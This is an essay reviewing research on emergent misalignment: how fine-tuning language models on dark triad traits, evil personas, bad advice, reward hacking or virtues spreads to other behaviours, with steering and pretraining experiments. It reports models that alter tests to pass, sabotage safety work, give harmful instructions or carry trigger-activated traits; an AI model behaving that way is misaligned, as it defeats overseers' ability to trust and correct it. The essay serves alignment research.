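Several groups have fine-tuned language models on one undesirable trait and then measured others. The others usually increase too, but the pattern only loosely matches the correlations among human traits. The pattern also depends on whether researchers measure how a model describes itself or how it responds to users. The effects of training on virtues can also spread to other traits, although Anthropic has found that they often do not spread far.

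### Models trained on dark triad questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, turned personality questionnaires into training data. For Machiavellianism they used 36 items, such as "honesty is the best policy in all cases". Each training example pairs one item with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever raises the Machiavellianism score. They did the same with 40 items for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, but dropped 20 of the psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because those items violated the company's usage policies.

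The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Four were "dark" versions, one for each dark triad trait and one for all three together, and four were "light" versions trained on the opposite answers. The researchers then tested every version five times on a different dark triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas and six choices about whether to deceive someone.

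In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act breaks a moral rule and leads to a worse outcome, so it is never justified. The untuned models endorsed harm in 22.3% of these dilemmas, and the versions trained on all three traits endorsed it in 44.3%. In the other ten, causing harm prevents something worse, and endorsement rose from 49.6% to 71.9%.

Comparing the two sets of dilemmas can separate concern about outcomes from a principled objection to harm. Suppose a model decides by outcomes with probability *U*, and in the remaining cases rejects harm on principle with probability *D*. It then rejects harm in *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* of the dilemmas where harm is never justified, and in (1 − *U*)*D* of those where harm prevents something worse. *U* is therefore the difference between the two rejection rates:

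| Version | Unjustified harm endorsed | Harm that prevents worse endorsed | *U* (outcomes) | *D* (principle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Trained on narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Trained on psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Trained on Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Trained on all three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

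In every dark version, the objection to harm weakened greatly, while concern about outcomes stayed the same or fell. Lulla and colleagues describe the Machiavellian versions as strategically flexible about morality, but a good strategist would pay at least as much attention to outcomes as before. A model that had become more likely to say yes would also have a lower *D*, so some of the change may not be moral.

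A habit of agreeing is a less likely explanation for the questionnaire scores, because half of the training answers were "strongly disagree" and the light versions' scores moved in the opposite direction after training on the same items with the answers reversed.

### Three traits or one factor

Scores on the dark triad questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 5, rose on all three traits whichever one the researchers trained:

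| Version | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Trained on Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Trained on narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Trained on psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| Trained on all three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, but so did the untuned models, so the increases in scores are better evidence than the final scores for a common factor over three separate traits. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores by 1.70 points, more than the 1.42 points from training on psychopathy itself.

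A fit based only on each training set's overall strength and how easily each scale moved comes close to the measured increases. The trained trait exceeded its fitted value by only 0.05 points for Machiavellianism and 0.04 for psychopathy, and by 0.22 for narcissism. So there was very little trait-specific learning, and most of it concerned narcissism, the trait least closely tied to the other two in people.

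The results mostly fit the human pattern, in which manipulation is more closely linked to cruelty than boasting is. The Machiavellian versions endorsed more unjustified harm than the narcissistic ones and scored higher on psychopathy. However, there were only seven base models and results varied widely among them, so the difference could be partly luck. In the deception task, the narcissistic versions lied more than the Machiavellian ones. Given three chances to lie for gain, they lied 1.62 times on average, compared with 1.43 for the Machiavellian versions and 1.03 for the untuned models.

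The training data were also broader than their size suggests. The 36 Machiavellianism items include statements about lying, cheating, sabotaging other people's efforts and getting rich. A model that learns to endorse all of these has already learned several vices, so its higher psychopathy score is not very surprising.

### How well the models match people

Lulla and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models closely mirror human antisocial behavior. For comparison, they gave 318 people the dark triad and empathy questionnaires, the dilemmas, the deception task, and some gambling and strategy games. They then tried to predict each dark trait from the other measures, using a form of regression that drops weak predictors.

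They tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. The measure of success, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as guessing the average score for everyone. It was 0.54 for psychopathy, 0.26 for Machiavellianism and −0.09 for narcissism, which is worse than guessing the average.

This undermines one of the claimed matches between the language models and people, because the model of human narcissism behind it had no predictive value for new people, which leaves hardly any human pattern to match. The narcissistic versions of the language models lied the most and scored higher on cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others feel, and Lulla and colleagues note that the same two measures predicted narcissism in people.

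Lulla and colleagues call affective dissonance (feeling good when others suffer) the central deficit connecting the dark traits in people. But in their own analysis of how the questionnaire scores were connected, affective resonance (sharing other people's feelings) had the strongest connections (1.21), followed by psychopathy (1.07) and dissonance (1.00).

A high score on the dissonance scale evidently means little dissonance, which makes the scale easy to misread. Untuned models averaged 4.64 out of 5, and people with darker traits scored lower. When Machiavellian training reduced the models' score to 2.39, they were reporting more pleasure in others' suffering. On this reading, the models resemble people, since dark traits go with a lack of empathy in both.

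The link between psychopathy and conduct looks different in people and language models. In people, none of the dilemmas, games or deception choices helped to predict psychopathy once the statistical model included empathy scores, age and gender. In the language models, psychopathy training more than doubled endorsement of unjustified harm. This could mean vices are more tightly linked in language models than in people, but the language models only answered questions about imaginary situations, which is closer to filling in another questionnaire than to hurting someone.

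The experiment cannot show whether the effect requires self-representation. Every training answer is in the first person, as in "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement", so a model could treat it as a fact about itself. The researchers also included a system prompt telling the model that it simulates personality profiles and should emulate the patterns associated with specific traits. A model could therefore have been playing a character, and the prompt came close to an instruction to generalize. A useful control would be to train a model on the same answers attributed to a named third person and then test the assistant.

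### Twenty-four traits in conversation

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, which measured traits from models' answers to realistic questions instead of their self-descriptions. They chose 24 traits, including spitefulness, narcissism, honesty, sycophancy and caring about the user. For each trait, they fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers that displayed it. Another model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers on all 24 traits. They also tried to remove or rewrite test questions that measured several traits at once.

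Other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the trained one. To see whether human psychology could predict which ones, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 construct a table of expected effects from published human correlations. They compared this forecast with several others:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
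| Average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Telling the model to display the trait | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

The forecast based on human correlations is clearly better than chance, but about as good as one that ignores the trained trait and assumes that all fine-tuning has the same effects. Its score rises to 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest human correlations. The test is also somewhat unfair to the explanation from human text, because it uses correlations among people rather than among descriptions of people. Some of the traits, such as claiming to be sentient, also have no close human counterpart.

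The second row of the table suggests a rival explanation. Many traits changed in the same direction whatever the researchers trained, a tendency they call drift. In the post-trained Qwen model, drift was strongly in the direction of the base model (a correlation of 0.88). Post-training may suppress many bad behaviors at once, and almost any further training may weaken that suppression. Vices would then increase together even if they were unrelated in human text.

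Drift cannot explain all of these effects, though. Fine-tuning on neutral data had much smaller effects than training on a trait, and fine-tuning on secure code did not misalign models in the original insecure-code study.

Some individual effects are hard to reconcile with human traits. Training on cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests (by 0.84 standard deviations), more punitive (0.62) and less caring toward the user (−0.52). Peysakhovich and colleagues found that people who cooperated were no more inclined than others to punish.

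Effects were also lopsided. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A correlation is the same in both directions, so trait covariation alone does not predict this. The effects were much more symmetrical with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. Some of the lopsidedness may come from the many incidental features in example answers written by another model.

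Across all their methods of inducing traits, Hunter and colleagues found three factors. One included narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another had caring and agreeableness at one end and punitiveness and spitefulness at the other. The third included honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Narcissism, spite and dishonesty were therefore on three different factors, whereas the D factor would put them together. The statistical method makes the factors uncorrelated, so their independence is not a finding. But a check against random data supported at least three factors in every model, which is more than we would expect if a single general factor explained nearly everything.

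In Hunter and colleagues' study, training on narcissism left spitefulness almost unchanged (−0.05), whereas in the questionnaire study, training on any of the three dark traits raised all three. The studies used different traits and models, so they can't be compared cleanly, but the same contrast appears in people, whose vices look much more closely connected in questionnaires than in individual acts.

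### Malicious characters and wrong advice

If a model infers what sort of character it is playing, training it on obviously malicious answers should have broader effects than training it on answers that are merely wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training using questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They had GPT-5 write 6,000 answers on each subject as an evil assistant that wants to cause suffering, and took the incorrect advice from OpenAI's earlier study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each dataset.

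The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which had almost no effect. Models trained on the evil answers kept nearly all their general knowledge, while those trained on the wrong advice lost some, so a loss of ability cannot explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that the same wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The difference may be due to model size, which also seemed to matter in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

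This fits the idea of an inferred character, but other accounts can explain it just as well. Su and colleagues used a method from Chen and colleagues to find an "evil" direction in Qwen's activations. The evil answers shifted the model further along this direction than the wrong advice did, and larger shifts were followed by more evil behavior. Overlapping directions would produce the same result. The evil data were narrow only in subject, and every answer was meant to be openly malicious, so the experiment mostly shows that malice learned in one subject appears in others. It gives less evidence about whether learning one vice leads to a different one.

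Su and colleagues have better evidence on that question from models trained to be sycophantic or to make up facts. In one experiment, they trained models to show a bad trait only when a particular word or phrase appeared in the prompt. The trigger sharply increased the intended trait while the other traits stayed low, as one would expect if the traits were fairly separate.

But the harm did spread in another experiment, which used harmful requests written in a style that suited each character. Models trained to make things up gave usable harmful instructions in 72% of attempts for Llama and 81% for Qwen, about as often as the evil versions did (76% and 81%). The untuned models almost never did. Training the models to invent things confidently seems to have made them comply with dangerous requests, but the experiment didn't include a version trained on harmless answers, and Hunter and colleagues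 showed that even neutral fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

*Emergent Misalignment* tracked Qwen 2.5 7B throughout fine-tuning and found that a model can start inventing more facts without becoming malicious at the same time. When the training data contained flawed medical information, invented facts increased early, and malicious answers followed 18 to 22 saved checkpoints later. When it contained flawed mathematics, the model invented more facts but did not become malicious. A single factor underlying both traits could still explain the delay in the medical case, if malice becomes visible only after a larger shift in that factor. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way, and it differs from *Knowingly Wrong*, in which false mathematics did produce misalignment.

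### Cheating and sabotage

Reward hacking is a more practical test case because it can arise in ordinary training, without anyone choosing malicious examples. For instance, a model rewarded for passing a program's tests might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models factual information about reward hacks and then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread to other misbehavior with an approach similar to telling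 the model during training that cheating is allowed. The educational version of the insecure-code data had a similar effect.

Training a model to cheat does not always make it misbehave so widely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by altering tests, skipping them or hardcoding the expected results. They also examined a model that had learned to cheat under a weak grader. Some misbehavior appeared on tests that covered deception about tools and sabotage of oversight, but all the models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. The effect was limited to behaviors close to cheating and did not include the wider malice that followed training on insecure code or bad advice. This is the expected pattern if vices spread according to how closely they are related.

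Cheating spreads easily to new tasks. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning on tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted approach. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, but the model broke the rules for higher reward in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task. It also broke rules on tasks where it had never done so before training. These results show one vice spreading across situations, as cheating does across classroom tests, but leave open whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes more prone to cruelty or sabotage.

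Psychologists do not seem to have measured whether people who cheat are more likely to sabotage the work of those who might catch them. The nearest evidence suggests a weak link between single acts. In Moshagen and colleagues' experiments, the D factor correlated at 0.34 with cheating and at 0.22 with paying to harm a stranger. If D alone connected these acts, they would correlate at 0.34 × 0.22, or about 0.07. People 2 standard deviations above average in cheating would then have about a 3.2% chance of being at least that far above average in harming strangers, compared with 2.3% for people overall.

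Long-run tendencies would correlate more strongly than single acts, and the misconduct records of people who used an affairs website suggest that one kind of real violation can be linked to another. But human behavior gives only modest reason to expect a model that cheats on code to start sabotaging safety work. Human writing may give stronger reason, since fictional characters who cheat often go on to silence a witness or destroy evidence.

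Sabotage could also follow from cheating for a practical reason. A model that benefits from cheating has an incentive to weaken whatever might detect it, whether or not cheats in its training text were also saboteurs. Researchers could test this by looking for vices that don't protect the cheating, such as cruelty to a user unconnected with the task. If those increased as well, a common factor or an inferred character would be a more likely explanation than a practical motive.

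### Training on virtues

If vices spread because traits are linked, virtues should spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026 by training models with reinforcement learning on conversations designed to require good judgment. The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone.

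The model trained on good behavior did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three. In a stricter experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best, and its score for avoiding deceptive reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A small improvement on the general misalignment questions from the insecure-code study was not statistically significant.

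The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the broader model's gains. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, so the choice of reward mattered. The broader model also refused 23.9% of prompts on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered. It may have learned to recognize tests, and its gains were smaller on tests built from real user traffic, though they still averaged 3.6 points.

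Training in health alone covers one subject but a range of virtues. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis may be using the same honesty when it admits that a coding task is impossible. The experiment therefore shows that good behavior can carry over to new subjects, which is easier than training in one virtue producing another. Researchers could test the explanation based on trait covariation in human text more directly by rewarding only truthfulness and then measuring fairness and kindness.

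There is little evidence that virtues cluster tightly in OpenAI's models. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between scores on different tests. That is above chance, but a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely to do well on another. Part of the reason may be that each test, like a single act by a person, is a noisy measure of a broader tendency.

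Training on virtue also changed how far a later vice spread. The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice: the one with beneficial training, and an earlier one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Earlier model | Model with beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| Health answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
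| Health answers for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but only the earlier one became much worse in general. The researchers note that they cannot rule out that any large amount of reinforcement learning would limit this general decline, because they did not include the model trained on ordinary tasks. Whatever the cause, later training can largely separate vices that would otherwise increase together, even though correlations in pretraining text may have linked them in the first place.

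### When good behavior stays narrow

Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models on situations similar to a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained the reasons for good behavior also helped. A model can apparently learn good conduct as a habit tied to particular situations, as Hartshorne and May thought children learned honesty, or learn something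 more general from the reasons behind it.

OpenAI's results and Lindsey's assessment may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI measured whether training helped on many tests. Training can do that and still leave a lot of misbehavior, which matters to a company deploying the model. For example, the health-only model got much better at not cheating on impossible coding tasks, but it still scored only 0.400 out of 1.

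Virtue may also spread less visibly than vice because post-trained models already behave well on most questions. On the dark triad questionnaire, the untuned models in Lulla and colleagues' study averaged about 2.5 across the three traits. The light versions averaged 1.89, a drop of about 0.6, while the version trained on all three dark traits rose by about 1.3. A model near the good end of a scale has little room to improve, so training on vice could appear to affect other traits far more than training on virtue does, even if the links among traits are equally strong in both cases.

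## Experiments that trace the effect to text or to the model's picture of itself

Fine-tuning experiments show that training a model on one vice can produce others, but they rarely show why. Models might learn the links between vices from human text. The links might also affect behavior only once the model applies them to itself, or at least to its assistant character. Researchers have tested the first idea by looking for the kind of text that activates a misaligned model's internal features, and by changing the pretraining data. They have tested the second mainly by asking misaligned models about themselves.

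### Web pages that activate misaligned features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made the most direct attempt to trace emergent misalignment to human writing. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison versions on good advice in the same fields. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of general questions, while the comparison versions almost never did.

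The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what had changed inside the models. These separate networks break a model's activations down into more than 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm. Harmful training made features for jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active.

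The researchers picked 126 features that looked relevant and strengthened them one at a time in the well-behaved versions. About a fifth of the features caused coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

They then measured how strongly a million web documents activated 23 of these features. The documents came from a public collection similar to the four models' pretraining data, which the developers have not published. The documents that activated the features most strongly included fan pages about villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and sarcastic opinion pieces.

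This is good evidence that ordinary web text contains material from which a model could learn such features. It is weaker evidence about trait covariation, because a feature that responds to villains will be active on pages about villains wherever the feature came from. To show that the vice cluster comes from text, researchers would need to measure how often pages describe the same person as a liar, a cheat and a bully, and whether those correlations predict which vices increase together in the model.

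### Training on the villain pages

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the documents themselves could misalign a model. They took 1,000 documents that strongly activated a feature, had a language model write a matching question for each, and cleaned up the formatting. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, and on random ones. The table shows the share of misaligned answers at one learning rate:

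| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Human documents picked by a feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human documents made many answers incoherent (73% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Gemma 3), and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 6.7% with human documents and 11.5% with synthetic pairs. Gemma 2's rate was slightly higher with human documents, at 8.6% compared with 7.5%. These rates come from few answers, and random human documents also produced little misalignment and many incoherent answers. Still, the human documents may have caused little misalignment mostly because a web page is a poor example of how to answer a question.

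Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with synthetic pairs based on selected documents as with pairs based on random ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the selected content accounts for most of the effect. In the table, that is true of Gemma 3, but for Gemma 2 the random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the selected ones.

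The missing control is a set of question-and-answer pairs that people wrote about the same material. The important factor would be the format if these pairs misaligned the models, and something about machine-written text if they did not.

### A villain in the assistant's role

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role. If so, a model can learn about villains from text that describes them, but it learns that the assistant is a villain only from answers in the assistant's voice. Alternatively, the model may learn a set of linked features from text, and anything that activates them while it is answering would produce the whole cluster of traits.

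The steering results seem to favor the alternative, because strengthening one feature was enough to produce the effect, without any training to tie that feature to the assistant. But the strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to turn an AI assistant evil. When the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote as a self-proclaimed harmful assistant, so the assistant role may already be part of the feature. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 are harder to explain as one evil assistant. On the same prompt, strengthening one produced fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another rigid rules about gender, and the third political rallying cries.

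A control like the one for the dark triad study could separate the two readings. Researchers could attribute the synthetic answers to a named villain during training and then question the assistant. If the assistant became just as misaligned, the effect would not require tying the answers to the assistant's role. If it stayed well behaved, that still would not establish that the effect depends on the model's picture of itself.

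The same pattern of one character growing stronger while another fades appeared earlier in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found "misaligned persona" features that became more active after training on bad advice, and steering with them could increase or reduce misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked at the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. However, many of the features that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment when weakened in the original model. Losing the usual assistant character therefore seems to allow misbehavior but cause little of it on its own.

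Another explanation of why harm spreads does not involve a character. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues note that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. They derive from the training algorithm that amplifying one feature also strengthens its neighbors, in proportion to their similarity. This is the overlapping-directions mechanism at the level of single features. It explains why harm spreads, but not whether the neighbors are similar because they occur together in text or for some other reason. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests that an even simpler factor could help explain which answers turn out misaligned, namely how much the activations for a test prompt overlap with those for the training prompts. Researchers who compare vices therefore need test questions that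 are equally similar to the training prompts.

### Why removing an "evil" direction can make a model worse

If narrow training only shifts a model among traits that it learned earlier, the relations among those traits should survive the training. In *Intrinsic Guardrails* (2026), Aneja, Mittal and colleagues identified directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and traits such as evil and sycophancy. They found that the relations among these directions were highly stable between well-behaved models and their misaligned versions. Directions taken from a model before harmful training could also be used to control misalignment afterwards.

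Removing the "evil" direction, or a more general one for good and bad social qualities, unexpectedly raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying either lowered it below 3%. By contrast, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing a misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to about 1% or less. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice also lowered the rate in a model trained on dangerous sports advice, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

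The choice of which end of the direction to call positive cannot explain the disagreement about removal. To remove a direction **v** of length 1 from the activations **h**, researchers compute

**h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**,

and the result is the same if they replace **v** with −**v**. What matters is where the model was before the removal. Suppose positive readings correspond to evil and "amplifying" means doubling the reading that is already there:

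| Model | Original reading | After removal | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on the good side | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| On the bad side | +2 | 0 | +4 |

Removal makes the model in the top row worse and the one in the bottom row better. Emergently misaligned models give mostly ordinary answers, so their average reading could easily still be on the good side. If it is, the top row would account for both of Aneja and colleagues' results.

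Another possibility is that the model needs the direction to recognize evil. A model that cannot tell that a plan is cruel has no basis for avoiding it, and a stronger signal might make it more cautious. This explanation would fit Aneja and colleagues' description of the directions as guardrails, and it would hold even if amplifying meant adding more of the evil direction. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by measuring the model's activation along the direction before they intervene, and checking whether the model can still identify cruelty in other people's writing after they remove the direction.

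The stable map is equally consistent with the common factor, overlapping directions and the persona selection model, because all three assume a structure that exists before fine-tuning. To show that this structure comes from human text, researchers would need to compare models pretrained on text with different trait correlations.

### Moving a direction to another model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a misalignment direction works outside the model it came from. They computed the difference between a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model's average activations on misaligned and aligned responses, then added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The recipient gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The effect is small, but it appeared with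 directions from three separate training runs. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to yield a direction.

The recipient model had never been trained on the harmful data, so it must already have been able to turn this direction into misbehavior. The direction also separated misaligned from aligned responses fairly well in the base model, before any post-training, but adding it to the base model mostly produced incoherent text. The representation apparently comes from pretraining, and post-training gives the model a way to act on it in conversation. This supports an origin in pretraining, though not necessarily in human-written text, since recent pretraining data may include text written by other AI models, as Drake and Eberstadt point out.

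The results count against a single evil direction, since a general factor should produce much more overlap between models. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations, the directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27. The other pairs among code, medicine, finance and sports ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Noise cannot explain these low figures, because directions from separate runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the code model's direction from it did not reduce misalignment.

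How much the misbehavior spread also depended on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In the 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, but full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, produced only 0.3%. The rate fell as the LoRA adapter's capacity increased, from 10.4% with the smallest adapter to 1.3% with the largest. Drake and Eberstadt think a small adapter relies on the existing misalignment direction because it lacks the capacity for a separate circuit for writing insecure code.

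Both methods started from the same model and used the same data, so trait covariation in the pretraining text cannot explain the difference by itself. It may determine which vices can spread, but the training method affects whether they do. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, so full fine-tuning is not a general safeguard.

Trying to block the direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from it throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, while pushes in random directions slightly reduced it. The model probably learned to compensate for the push. If the task favors a reading of +1 and the researchers subtract 2, the model has to learn +3 to fit the data, and the +3 remains when they stop subtracting.

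A transplant between models that share pretraining cannot show which part of the pretraining mattered. To find that out, researchers would need a recipient model pretrained on different text, such as text with few villains, and a way to match its internal dimensions to the donor's.

### Making and breaking links between traits

If links between traits are simply learned, it should be possible to create new ones. In a July 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a small LoRA adapter that made a Qwen model write in capital letters. The researcher then trained the underlying model to love owls with the adapter attached but frozen, and to answer normally with it detached. Afterwards, the model showed no special interest in owls unless something put it into a similar internal state. A new adapter for capital letters did this, as did a steering vector, examples in the prompt and starting the answer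 in capitals. Instructing the model to write in capitals largely failed to do so.

The researcher then linked owls to misalignment, using an adapter trained on harmful financial advice. When new financial adapters misaligned the model, it named owls as its favorite animal about 92% of the time. With two other kinds of harmful training data, it did so 64% and 74% of the time. So owls were linked partly to something that different forms of misalignment share. This is hard to reconcile with the small overlaps that Drake and Eberstadt measured, unless a modest shared component is enough to produce the effect.

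A love of owls is not a known trait of wicked characters in human text, so a link between traits can arise without trait covariation in that text. Finding a link in a model therefore does not show that it came from human text.

The same approach could weaken existing links. Over five rounds, the researcher attached new adapters for bad medical advice and trained the underlying model to keep behaving normally outside medicine:

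| Adapter's training data | Broad misalignment before | After | Harmful answers within the subject before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial advice | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports advice | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

The models still learned to give harmful financial and sports advice, but the misconduct spread only about half as much. So a model can learn one form of misconduct without most of the rest, even when its pretraining text is unchanged. This fits a learned correlation between the vices and is hard to reconcile with any claim that they are inseparable.

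The procedure might have made the model resist all broad change, even harmless change. One could test this by training the treated model on a harmless habit, such as writing recipes in the style of a pirate, and checking whether the habit still spreads to other subjects. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the model's picture of itself plays a role, because although it trained no explicit beliefs about being misaligned, the question "What is your favorite animal?" is about the assistant.

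### Whether other characters change too

Another way to test the assistant character's part in the effect is to check whether a model's other characters change with it. One set of measurements compared models' activations in dozens of roles before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activations in all the roles shifted in much the same direction, but this also happened in a model that stayed well behaved, so the common shift is not specific to misalignment. The assistant role often shifted further than the others, and the gap was larger in more misaligned models, though only the Qwen family included enough models for a meaningful statistical test. The pattern suggests that fine-tuning affects the assistant in a particular way on top of a general change. Activations alone do not show whether the other characters behave any worse.

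Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that misaligned models become worse at playing characters in general. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values in different roles, then measured how much the answers differed between roles and how consistent they were within each one. If harmful training blurs characters together, some misbehavior could come from failing to stay in the assistant role rather than from adopting a malicious one. This is compatible with Aneja and colleagues' stable map, because a model could retain the relations between traits and still lose track of which traits its current character should have.

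### Pretraining on text about AIs

The experiments described so far started from models that had already finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent machines and nonhuman beings. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

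The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other:

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
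| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is the clearest causal evidence that pretraining text can affect how a model behaves as an assistant, and it supports the prediction that models draw on what they have read about AIs. The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, which did not carry over to new situations. One reason may be that ordinary text already contains so many badly behaved AIs that adding a few more makes little difference.

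The advantage of the good examples persisted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. But the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behavior may make it easier to target in post-training.

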